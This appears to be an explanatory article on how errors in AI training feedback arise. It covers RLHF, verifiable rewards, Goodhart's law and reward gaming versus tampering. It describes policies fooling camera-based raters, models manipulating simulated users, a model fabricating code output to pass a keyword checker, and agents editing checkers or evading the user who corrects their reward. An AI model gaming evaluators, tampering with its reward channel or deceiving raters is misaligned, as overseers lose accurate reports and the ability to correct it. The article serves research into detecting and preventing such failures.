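# Feedback corruption caused by the agent being trained: tampering, manipulated evaluators and partial observability

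## How systems learn from feedback, and where errors enter

Feedback corruption is error in the rewards, ratings or comparisons that developers use to train an AI system. Some errors have nothing to do with the system, such as a contractor clicking the wrong button or a misprint in an answer key. Others result from the system's behaviour, as when a fluent but false answer persuades a rater. These are a particular problem because training reinforces whatever behaviour received a high score, even if the score was a mistake.

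The training method here is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the system so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. The system's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions or responses, and is now usually a large neural network. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A helpful answer or a tidy room has no comparable score, so developers use an evaluator, which may be a person, another model or a test program. The feedback channel is everything between the behaviour and the number used in training (sensors, logs, the evaluator, the recording of the verdict). The number it produces is the observed reward. The true reward is what the designers want the behaviour to be worth, and the training algorithm has no access to it.

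### One pass through the loop

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the version of the loop that most later ones are based on. One of their tasks was to make a simulated robot do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to specify in code.

The policy begins by acting more or less at random in the simulator. Each run produces a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in that run. Software cuts clips of one to two seconds from these trajectories and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. The answers go into a database, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns from them to score each moment of behaviour so that the clips people preferred get higher totals. The reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy towards behaviour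 that the reward model scores highly. The updated policy then produces new clips, and the process repeats.

According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip took about 900 such judgements and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated some 70 hours of simulated experience. A reward model is needed because nobody can watch everything a policy does during training. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, so the rewards that drive learning are mostly predictions of what a person would have said.

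### Human judgements and automatic checks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the name for this loop when people supply the judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to all the pairs in each ranking (nine responses give 36 pairs). Finally, the policy answered prompts from a set of 31,000 without human labels, and the reward model alone scored the answers.

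That last stage usually discourages large changes to the policy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write the standard objective as the expected score minus a penalty, which is a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from that of a reference model. Without this penalty, the policy may drift to responses that exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Some newer methods, including direct preference optimization, use no separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons.

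In practice, developers repeat the loop many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which preference data and reward models keep changing. Responses from one version of the policy can therefore be used to train the reward model that trains the next version.

For mathematics and code, a program can take the evaluator's place. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. A response earns a fixed reward if the function finds it correct and zero otherwise. The function may compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against tests.

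*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in such checks, describes the update rule that DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, made popular. The policy produces a group of responses to one prompt. The algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight responses pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or roughly 1.7, and each failing one about −0.6. Training makes the two passing responses more likely and the other six less so. If the checker wrongly passed one of the two, training reinforces it as much as the correct one. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the policy learns nothing from the group.

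Many tasks lie between these cases. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a third form alongside RLHF and RLVR. In it, a rubric divides the quality of an open-ended response into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and a formula combines the verdicts into a single reward. Developers also still use human preferences. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the training material.

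### What a comparison reveals

To get from "A is better than B" to a number, researchers need a model of how evaluators choose. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, state the standard one. Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s. The return G of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards possibly discounted by a factor γ per step:

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

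The value of a policy, J, is the average return of the trajectories it produces. For a chatbot the trajectory is often a single response, and return and reward coincide. An evaluator who sees two complete trajectories A and B prefers A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and β expresses how sensitive the evaluator is to differences in value. If β = 1 and the returns are 3 for A and 1 for B, the evaluator picks A, the better trajectory, with probability σ(2), or about 88% of the time. With β = 0.5, the probability of picking A falls to about 0.73. Returns of 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities as 3 and 1.

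The calculation also works in reverse, so anyone who knows β and observes that evaluators choose A 88% of the time can compute that A's return exceeds B's by 2. Enough comparisons of every pair reveal all the differences, which determine every return up to a single unknown constant added to all of them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the underlying theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The unknown constant doesn't matter for training, because adding the same amount to every return leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So under full observation, and if the choice model is right, comparisons contain enough information to find the best policy.

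This result depends on the evaluator's mistakes. Someone who always chose the better trajectory would reveal only the order of the returns. The frequency of wrong choices also reveals the size of the differences, because evaluators err often when two returns are close and rarely when they are far apart. Skalse and colleagues stress that the theorem relies heavily on this exact pattern of noise and on unlimited data, and real evaluators fit the pattern imperfectly. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. With that correction, the 88% in the example becomes 84%, and the probability of choosing the better clip never exceeds 95%, however unequal the pair.

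Disagreement among evaluators therefore does not by itself show that something has gone wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If all pairs of responses were equally hard to judge and the contractors judged independently, that rate would mean each contractor picked the generally favoured response about 84% of the time, which is close to the worked example.

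### False positives and false negatives

A pass-or-fail check can reward an incorrect response, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the checker as a noisy channel with separate rates for the two errors, the probability that an incorrect response passes and the probability that a correct response fails. Ratings and comparisons have no pass mark, but the terms still apply loosely. A false positive is then a judgement more favourable than the true reward warrants.

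Different kinds of checkers tend to make different errors. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested widely used rule-based answer checkers for mathematics and found that more than 99% of the answers that passed were correct, but about 14% of correct answers failed. Hand-written rules tend to miss obvious equivalences, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Unit tests for code more often accept wrong answers, since a faulty program passes if no test triggers the fault. Language models used as checkers are often too lenient as well. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, one such model passed 33.6% of incorrect answers, while a rule-based checker passed none.

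The false positive rate differs from the share of rewards that are undeserved, which also depends on how often the policy is right. If a checker passes 2% of incorrect responses and fails 14% of correct ones, and a weak policy gets 100 of 1,000 answers right, the checker rewards 86 correct answers and 18 incorrect ones, so about one reward in six goes to a wrong answer. Once the policy gets 700 right, the same checker rewards 602 correct answers and 6 incorrect ones, so about one reward in a hundred goes to a wrong answer. A figure for "the error rate of the feedback" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the policy was producing when someone measured it.

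### Where errors enter

Behaviour passes through several stages on its way to becoming a training signal, and each can fail by itself.

The evaluator judges a record that may misrepresent what happened. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a robot hand had to grasp an object while people watched through a single camera. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so the hand only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this instance by adding thick lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. Evaluators who see only part of what happened face the same problem more generally. Automatic checks also rely on records. Most answer checkers look only at the final answer, which software must first extract from the response. Gupta and Joshi note that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on mathematics problems by up to 10 percentage points.

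An accurate record still needs interpretation. In Lang and colleagues' model, the evaluator uses the record to assign probabilities to what may have happened, then judges the average return across those possibilities. An installation log without error messages could mean that the installation worked, or that the messages went somewhere the evaluator never looks. An automatic check uses an answer key instead of beliefs, and answer keys contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong.

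The evaluator may also apply a different standard from the one the designers want, even when the evaluator understands what happened. The contractors in Ouyang and colleagues' project had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users intended. During training, their instructions put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation, the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what the researchers cared about most. Even if every contractor had followed the training instructions exactly, the labels would still have departed from the true reward. Formal checks have the same limitation, since a proof checker can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement captures the problem someone meant to pose.

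Finally, software has to store the judgement. Christiano and colleagues' database kept each comparison as two clips and a label. It recorded a tie as an even split and left out pairs that the person could not compare, so the data lacked the hardest cases. A plain preference label also omits how strong the preference was. A more drastic failure is possible if the policy has access to the files or programs that hold the score, because it may then change the score after an honest evaluation, which is the simplest case of tampering. If the policy learns from a reward model trained on the stored labels, that model adds its own errors. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training labels, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors.

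A misprinted answer key stays misprinted whatever the policy does. The camera in the robot experiment didn't move either, but the error arose only because the policy moved the hand to one particular spot. Knowing the stage at which an error entered is not enough to predict what training will do with it. Whether the error is in the record, the evaluator's belief, the evaluator's standard or the stored label, one also has to know whether the policy's behaviour can change how often the error occurs and whom it favours.

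## Errors from outside and errors the policy causes

In principle, we can tell whether an error depends on the policy by imagining a different policy with the same tasks and evaluators. If the error's probability, given the true reward, would stay the same, the error is exogenous. If it would change, the error is agent-induced corruption.

### The replacement test

Let x be the task, r* the true reward, r the observed reward and π the policy. An error is exogenous if

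P(r | r*, x, π) = P(r | r*, x, π′) for every pair of policies π and π′.

For a pass-or-fail checker, this means the false positive and false negative rates on each task are the same for all policies. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, use a stricter condition for what they call random noise. Given the true reward, the error must be independent of both the task and the response, as when a program flips a fixed share of labels. They contrast this with systematic errors, which depend on the task and the response, and whose rates can change during training because the model may learn to trigger or avoid them.

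The test holds the true reward constant because a policy can make evaluators err more often without corrupting anything. With β = 1, an evaluator who follows the standard choice model picks the worse of two responses 12% of the time if their returns differ by 2, and 38% of the time if they differ by 0.5. The evaluator therefore makes more mistakes as training brings the returns of a policy's responses closer together. These errors are still exogenous, because the evaluator would err at the same rate on equally close pairs from any other policy.

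The task has to stay constant for a similar reason. Suppose 800 of 1,000 problems are easy and have correct answer keys, while 50 of the 200 hard ones have misprinted keys. A weak policy that solves only the easy problems never has a correct answer rejected. A strong policy that solves all 1,000 has 5% of its correct answers rejected, so its false negative rate is higher even though the marking doesn't depend on the policy. Comparing the policies problem by problem shows that they are marked the same way, because a correct answer to a problem with a misprinted key is rejected under both.

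Keeping the evaluators means starting with the same people and machines in the condition they were in before the policy acted. Anything the policy then does to them counts as the policy's effect. Without this rule, the test would miss persuasion and sabotage.

The result also depends on which policies could be swapped in. A chatbot that only produces text cannot reach the database that stores its ratings, so recording errors there are exogenous for every version of it. An agent with access to that database could change the ratings, and the errors would no longer be exogenous. In practice, it is useful to compare policies that training could plausibly produce.

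The definition refers to the true reward, so nobody can apply it using the feedback alone. Egashira and colleagues avoided this limitation by training on arithmetic problems, where a program can compute every correct answer and the experimenters can add errors they designed.

### Exploitation and interference

A policy can cause errors by exploiting a fixed channel, which means moving towards behaviour that the channel already misjudges. It can also interfere with the channel, changing the evaluator, the sensors, the software or the records so that the same behaviour gets a different judgement. On a single task, the false positive rate (FPR) shows the difference:

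FPR = Σ q(y) · v(y)

Here q(y) is the share of the policy's incorrect responses that are y, v(y) is the probability that the channel passes y, and the sum is over all incorrect responses. Exploitation changes q and interference changes v.

One of the faults that Egashira and colleagues built into their checker made it pass any response containing a certain keyword. If such a checker is otherwise perfect and 1% of a policy's incorrect responses contain the word, the false positive rate is 1%. If the policy learns to use the word every time, the rate rises to 100%, even though the checker hasn't changed. A policy with access to the checker's code could also reach 100% by editing it, without changing its responses.

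Developers could tell a change in the feedback channel from exploitation of an unchanged one by keeping a set of old responses and having the channel judge them again later. If their scores stay the same, the channel has probably not changed, and any growth in error comes from exploitation. The set needs to include the subjects where the channel may have changed, because an evaluator whom the policy has misled about medicine may still score history essays as before.

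Errors that depend on the policy can also become rarer during training, because training pushes the policy away from responses that a checker wrongly rejects. But it also pushes the policy towards responses that the checker wrongly accepts. An exploitable error is therefore a wrongly favourable judgement that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Hard cases

A rater who presses the wrong key once in fifty judgements, whatever is on the screen, produces exogenous error. The case is less clear if long responses tire the rater. A policy that writes long responses then causes more slips, and the extra slips are a mild form of interference because the policy has changed the rater's condition.

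In a standard case of exploitation, raters already prefer long answers before the policy exists, and the policy gains undeserved approval by writing more. The definition is hard to apply here because it cannot classify an individual label. Raters would have wrongly favoured some long answers under almost any policy, so the corruption this policy induces is the difference between the raters' error rate under it and their error rate under a reference policy.

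*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The replacement test shows that the policy causes this error, since a robot that stays out of the shower never triggers the fault. It is harder to decide whether the robot is exploiting the channel or interfering with it. If the sensor misreads anything in the shower but works again outside it, the robot has exploited a blind spot. If the water damages the sensor, so that it misreads the kitchen as well, the robot has interfered with the channel. The robot may have taken the same steps in both cases, so the distinction depends on whether the fault belongs to the place or to the sensor's later condition, and a short circuit that lasts exactly as long as the shower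 fits either description.

Errors that an outsider puts into the data by poisoning labels need not be exogenous. An attacker who flips a random tenth of all labels does create exogenous noise. But *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers users who deliberately give positive feedback to harmful behaviour in order to encourage it. Those errors attach to a particular kind of response, so a policy that produces more of it receives more undeserved approval and exploits a flaw that someone else planted. The definition is even harder to apply when an attacker watches the policy and adjusts the attack, because it is unclear whether the attacker is one of the evaluators to keep constant or part of the world that reacts to the policy.

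Random label noise can also become an error that the policy can exploit once a reward model is trained on the labels. Suppose there are 200 features of style that have no bearing on quality, such as opening with a question. For each one, evaluators make ten comparisons between equally good responses with and without the feature, and choose at random. By chance, about 22 of the features will win or lose by at least eight to two. A reward model fitted to these labels may learn that some of the 22 features are good, and it will then give the same undeserved bonus every time the policy uses them. The error is exogenous in the labels but exploitable in the reward model's scores, so anyone applying the test has to name the stage. Relabeling the same comparisons at random would probably remove most of these mistakes but might introduce others.

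Honest persuasion is the hardest case to classify. Suppose an evaluator wrongly believes that a proof technique is invalid, and the policy's response correctly explains why it works. The evaluator now marks old proofs differently, which looks like interference under the re-marking check, but also makes fewer mistakes. The policy has changed the channel without corrupting it, since corruption requires an error and the change removed one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) separates tampering from legitimate corrections and accidents by two criteria: what initiated the change and whether it benefits the user. Good arguments from the policy meet the second criterion.

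This answer works only if the true reward is something other than the evaluator's current opinion. If designers define the true reward as whatever the evaluator approves of after reading the response, then successful persuasion never counts as an error, however dishonest it is. When the designers' standard is a person's own preferences, as with a system that recommends films, it may be very hard to say which changes of mind are improvements, and the definition does not resolve this difficulty.

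### Corruption without intent

None of these cases required the policy to have goals. Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses happen to contain a feature that earns undeserved reward, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of the feature by 1.5. After 12 rounds, more than half of the responses contain it, and after 20 rounds, about 97% do. The process needs only variation in the responses and an algorithm that reinforces high scores.

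Williams and colleagues trained language models on the ratings of simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users who were susceptible. The training method could find manipulative strategies only by sampling responses at random. When made to write out their reasoning before responding, the trained models mostly justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, though some of the reasoning showed a willingness to deceive. Because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a response, Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about intent, but they could still measure the harmful behaviour.

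In this literature, "incentive" has a technical meaning that doesn't imply a motive. Everitt and Hutter draw causal influences as arrows in a diagram and look for a path from the agent's action, through some variable such as the reward function, to the reward. If such a path exists, influencing that variable may help to maximise reward. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that there is always such a path when people rate behaviour, because they have to observe it first. This holds even when the interaction is a single response.

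Intent makes no difference to the replacement test, but it does matter for some other concepts. Ward and colleagues, for example, mention a definition of manipulation as influence that is intentional and covert. According to one reply below their post, a content recommender need not be optimised to use covert means. It is enough that nothing in its training makes it avoid them, since they may be the easiest way to get reward.

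### What others call these errors

Everitt and Hutter use "reward hacking" for any case where an agent gets reward without doing the task. They divide it into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes reward, and reward tampering, where the agent modifies that process. An agent that tampers changes the objective to fit the world, whereas an agent normally tries to change the world to satisfy the objective. Gaming corresponds roughly to exploitation, and tampering to interference.

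The paper further divides tampering by whether the agent changes the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or its input. The border between tampering and gaming is uncertain, because the paper treats changing the input, such as by gluing a picture in front of a camera, as tampering but also describes it as a specific variety of gaming. Some variation in the input is harmless (a robot that turns its head changes its camera's view), so the definition counts only changes beyond an "intended range of variation" as tampering.

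What counts as tampering with the reward function also depends on the designers' intentions. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, an agent moves around a grid where stepping on certain tiles changes the reward for collecting rocks or diamonds. The usual mathematical description of such a world lists states, actions, transitions and rewards, but it doesn't mark those tiles as part of the reward function. The designers have to specify that, along with the conditions under which the reward function is supposed to operate. Here, one condition is that the agent does not walk around the user, who would correct a mistaken reward function. An agent that avoids the user leaves the channel unchanged but still counts as tampering, so interference has to include preventing a change that would otherwise have happened.

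Williams and colleagues called their own results "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering". Everitt and Hutter had used "feedback tampering" for manipulating users into giving feedback that raises the agent's reward but doesn't benefit the users. Williams and colleagues thought "tampering" suited deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values. In their experiments, the policy seemed to be exploiting flaws in how users already gave ratings, though they conceded that mathematically it could also be described as tampering.

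One label may not fit all of their test scenarios. In one, a booking tool fails and the policy claims that the booking succeeded. This is exploitation, because the user cannot see the tool's output and rates the response as any such user would. In another, the policy encourages an undecided user to do something harmful, the user enjoys it, and that experience raises the user's later ratings. This is closer to interference, because the policy has changed its evaluator's condition.

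Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward, whatever the mechanism. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. For example, a checker with a 2% false positive rate and a 14% false negative rate on every task gives an average reward of 0.02 + 0.84p, where p is the share of correct responses. This proxy is unhackable because the average can rise only if p rises.

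Exogenous errors can nevertheless make a proxy hackable if they vary between tasks. A policy that learns to solve five more problems with correct answer keys, but forgets how to solve ten with misprinted keys, scores higher even though it solves fewer problems overall. Conversely, a policy may exploit its raters' preference for long answers while its answers also improve, so it induces corruption without performing worse. "Reward hacking" in this sense and "agent-induced corruption" therefore overlap, but each can occur without the other.

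### Variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people optimise for it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. In the paper's basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but sees only a metric, and selects the states of the world in which the metric is above some threshold. Training that reinforces high-scoring behaviour resembles this selection.

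In the regressional variant, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise. If the goal and the noise both follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same spread, a response with a score of 4 has an expected true value of 2. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount, here one half. However, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and metric, meaning how common very large discrepancies are. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful, and long tails favour the harmful outcome.

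Whether regressional error is induced corruption depends on whether the noise repeats. If the channel draws new noise for every judgement, a response that was scored too high by chance is no more likely than any other to be scored too high again, and the error is exogenous. If the noise is a fixed property of each response, as in the scores of a finished reward model, the policy can keep producing the responses that score too high, and the error becomes exploitation.

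All extremal error is exploitation, because the metric tracks the goal in ordinary conditions and optimisation pushes the system into conditions where it doesn't. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. The assumed relationship between metric and goal may also have been wrong everywhere, but too slightly to notice in ordinary conditions, as when a straight line fits a curve well over a short range. A reward model trained only on clips from early in the policy's training can fail in either way when the policy starts to behave differently. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal error as harder to anticipate than regressional error because the change in behaviour is sharp.

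The causal variant arises when the regulator acts on the system instead of only selecting from it. In the clearest form, the regulator manipulates the metric, as when a teacher changes the grades but the pupils have learned nothing more. A policy that does this to its own score is interfering with the channel. It is also interfering if it acts on something between the goal and the metric, such as the log an evaluator uses to infer what happened. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the regulator raises a shared cause of the goal and the metric. For example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skills may raise the scores on two tests and make each a poorer guide to the other. This is at most exploitation because the marking stays the same, and the overall result need not be worse.

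Adversarial error involves another agent with its own goals. It includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. This is the closest analogy to reinforcement learning, which also rewards a measured result. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the standard cobra effect as a form of metric manipulation. By the definitions used here, the breeders exploited a fixed channel, because the officials still counted dead cobras correctly. If the breeders had bribed the officials to inflate the count, they would have interfered with the channel.

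The adversarial variant also covers agents that know how the regulator will select and act beforehand to make the selection serve their own goals. A policy would have to anticipate its own training to do this, so this is the only case in the taxonomy whose description includes something like intent.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. Both objections fit the comparison with the replacement test, because the adversarial variant includes exploitation as well as interference, and the regressional variant includes some errors that the policy does not cause.

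### Is the difference one of degree?

Much of this material suggests that the difference between outside errors and errors the policy causes is a matter of degree. Every response has some effect on the person who reads it, so no human evaluator is completely fixed. Even accidental misclicks may depend a little on what the policy writes. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that their results fitted either of two descriptions, and Everitt and Hutter's "intended range of variation" leaves room for judgement.

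Everitt and colleagues went further and did not distinguish exploitation from interference in their formal model. In each state s, a corruption function C converts the true reward r* into the observed reward r = C(s, r*). A function of this form can describe the robot in the shower, a boat in a racing game that circles a lagoon hitting the same targets while losing every race, and an agent that hijacks its reward channel. If a state includes the condition of the sensors and the evaluator, then states with a damaged sensor or a misled evaluator are just more states where C gives the wrong value, and interfering with the channel means moving to one of them.

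If errors are exogenous, error rates measured under today's policy will also hold for tomorrow's, as long as the tasks and evaluators stay the same. Even a slight dependence on the policy removes that guarantee. The present size of the dependence matters less than whether training rewards increasing it, because a small effect can then grow. The feature that appeared in 1% of responses, for example, would have been easy to dismiss in the first round. A rater's slight tiredness after long answers, however, may never grow into anything serious, because random slips give training no consistent behaviour to reinforce.

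Exploitation and interference can call for different remedies, even though one function can represent both in the formal model and the line between them depends partly on description, as the shower example shows. Everitt and Hutter propose, among other things, a reward function that takes into account the whole history of the agent's actions and observations. Such a function could give no reward to an agent that had taped a picture over its camera, because the taping would be in the history. The proposal does not work in general against an agent that replaces the reward function, because the original function is no longer in use. Human feedback has a similar limit. People who notice that a policy is exploiting a flaw in its reward model can rate the behaviour badly and retrain the model, but this works only if the policy has not influenced them or their ratings.

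## What training does with random errors and with errors it can exploit

Two checkers that make mistakes equally often can train very different policies. Random mistakes shrink the difference in reward between good and bad work, which mostly slows learning. If the policy can trigger a mistake, training may teach it to do that instead of the work, even if the mistake was rare at first. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate.

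### Why random errors preserve the ranking

Suppose a pass-or-fail checker has a false positive rate of ρ⁺ and a false negative rate of ρ⁻, both the same for every task and response. Let the true reward r* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. An incorrect response then earns an average observed reward of ρ⁺, and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. One line covers both cases:

E[r | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r*

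A policy that is right a share p of the time therefore earns ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)p on average. If we compare two policies with shares p₁ and p₂, the first term cancels and the difference in observed reward is

(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)(p₁ − p₂).

If 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is positive, better policies have higher average scores. If it is zero, all policies have the same average score, and if it is negative, worse policies have higher average scores.

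For example, suppose honest attempts at a task succeed 30% of the time and worthless ones never succeed. A perfect checker gives them average rewards of 0.30 and 0. If the checker flips 20% of its verdicts at random in both directions, the gap between them is multiplied by 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. Honest attempts now earn 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38 and worthless ones earn 0.20. The gap shrinks to 0.18, but honest attempts still earn more.

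Algorithms that compare each response with the average of its group also remove the constant ρ⁺. This leaves the correct signal multiplied by the bracket, although Gupta and Joshi note that dividing by the group's standard deviation adds a further factor. According to their survey, Rad and colleagues used this result to predict that learning slows when the bracket is positive, drifts when it is zero and collapses when it is negative. Their experiments on code generation matched the prediction, but the type of error also affected the score. With the bracket at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when the noise was mainly false negatives and 14.6 when it was mainly false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise.

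### How a rare trigger takes over

Now suppose the checker's only flaw is that it passes any response containing a certain trigger. Honest attempts still succeed 30% of the time, responses with the trigger are worthless, and the trigger initially appears in 1% of outputs. Of every 1,000 outputs, 10 contain the trigger and pass, while 693 of the 990 honest attempts are incorrect and fail. The checker therefore passes 10 of the 703 bad outputs, a false positive rate of about 1.4%, which makes it look far better than a checker that flips 20% of its verdicts.

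Exponential weights is a simple model of training. Each step multiplies the share of each kind of behaviour by e raised to its average observed reward times a step size, then rescales the shares to add up to one. With a step size of 1, each step multiplies the share of honest work by e^0.3 and that of the trigger by e^1 before rescaling, so the odds of the trigger against honest work grow by a factor of e^0.7, or about 2. The odds start at 1 to 99 and become even after ln(99)/0.7 ≈ 6.6 steps, so the trigger overtakes honest work at the seventh step.

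| Step | Outputs with the trigger | Average observed reward | Average true reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 19% |
| 7 | 58% | 0.70 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 12 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.01 | 98% |

The 20% random flips, by contrast, only slow the shift towards honest work. The ratio of honest to worthless work grows by a factor of e^0.18 per step instead of e^0.30, so any given shift takes about 1.7 times as many steps.

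This model assumes that honest attempts never improve. If their success rate rose by ten percentage points per step, from 30% to 100%, the trigger's advantage would disappear after seven steps, when only 14% of outputs would contain it. The model also assumes that the trigger replaces honest work. If the policy can add the trigger to an honest attempt, successful and failed attempts both earn the full reward. Training then no longer favors successful attempts, so performance stays at 30% instead of falling to zero.

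### Training on arithmetic with faulty checkers

Egashira and colleagues observed all of these outcomes in language models. They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six terms, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for 500 steps with 256 responses per step. With a correct checker, the share of right answers rose from about 20% to about 90%. They then repeated the training with different errors built into the checker.

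Some errors were random flips of either correct or incorrect verdicts. Others were systematic false negatives, such as rejecting correct answers that used a common mathematical formatting mark. The systematic false positives came mainly from the keyword rule described earlier and from a rule that passed answers close enough to the correct one. After training, the researchers tested each policy on 500 new problems with a correct checker. These are the percentages of single attempts that were right:

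| Error in the training checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes 20% of incorrect answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Passes 50% of incorrect answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Fails 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
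| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delayed run, performance lags behind that of a run with a correct checker but eventually gets close to it. Random errors mostly caused delay. So did the formatting rule, because the policy learned to avoid the mark and then received accurate feedback. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only caused a delay. Its false negative rate started near 100%, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. But if a checker rejects every answer to a certain kind of problem, the policy has no way around the error and gets no useful signal about those problems.

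In a plateau, performance improves and then stalls. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every response in a group then earned the same reward, so the algorithm had nothing to reinforce. The "Certainly" policy stalled for the same reason. It put the word at the start of mostly sound reasoning and passed the check whether or not its answer was right.

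With "python", true performance collapsed. The policy began to write code instead of just adding the word to its usual answers. It could not run the code, and it invented the output. For the sum above, which equals 79.637, it reported −33.054.

Egashira and colleagues gave each policy 16 attempts per problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. The "Certainly" version of Qwen, whose performance had plateaued, solved 90.0%, almost as many as the 91.0% solved after training with a correct checker. It could still do the arithmetic but had not become reliable at it. The "python" version, whose performance had collapsed, solved 4.0%, compared with 86.2% for the untrained model, so it had lost an ability it started with.

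The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In one comparison, the researchers took a checker that accepted approximate answers on both sides of the correct answer and made it accept only those above or only those below. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse policies, especially for OLMo. This is probably because it systematically pushed the policy towards overestimates or underestimates.

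The three outcomes also appeared with two other training algorithms, across three random seeds, and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But a real checker may have several flaws that interact.

### Which triggers take over

To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. If S is the set of responses that contain trigger t, and A*(y) is the advantage that response y would receive from a correct checker, then

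C(t) = (1/|S|) Σ A*(y), summed over the responses y in S.

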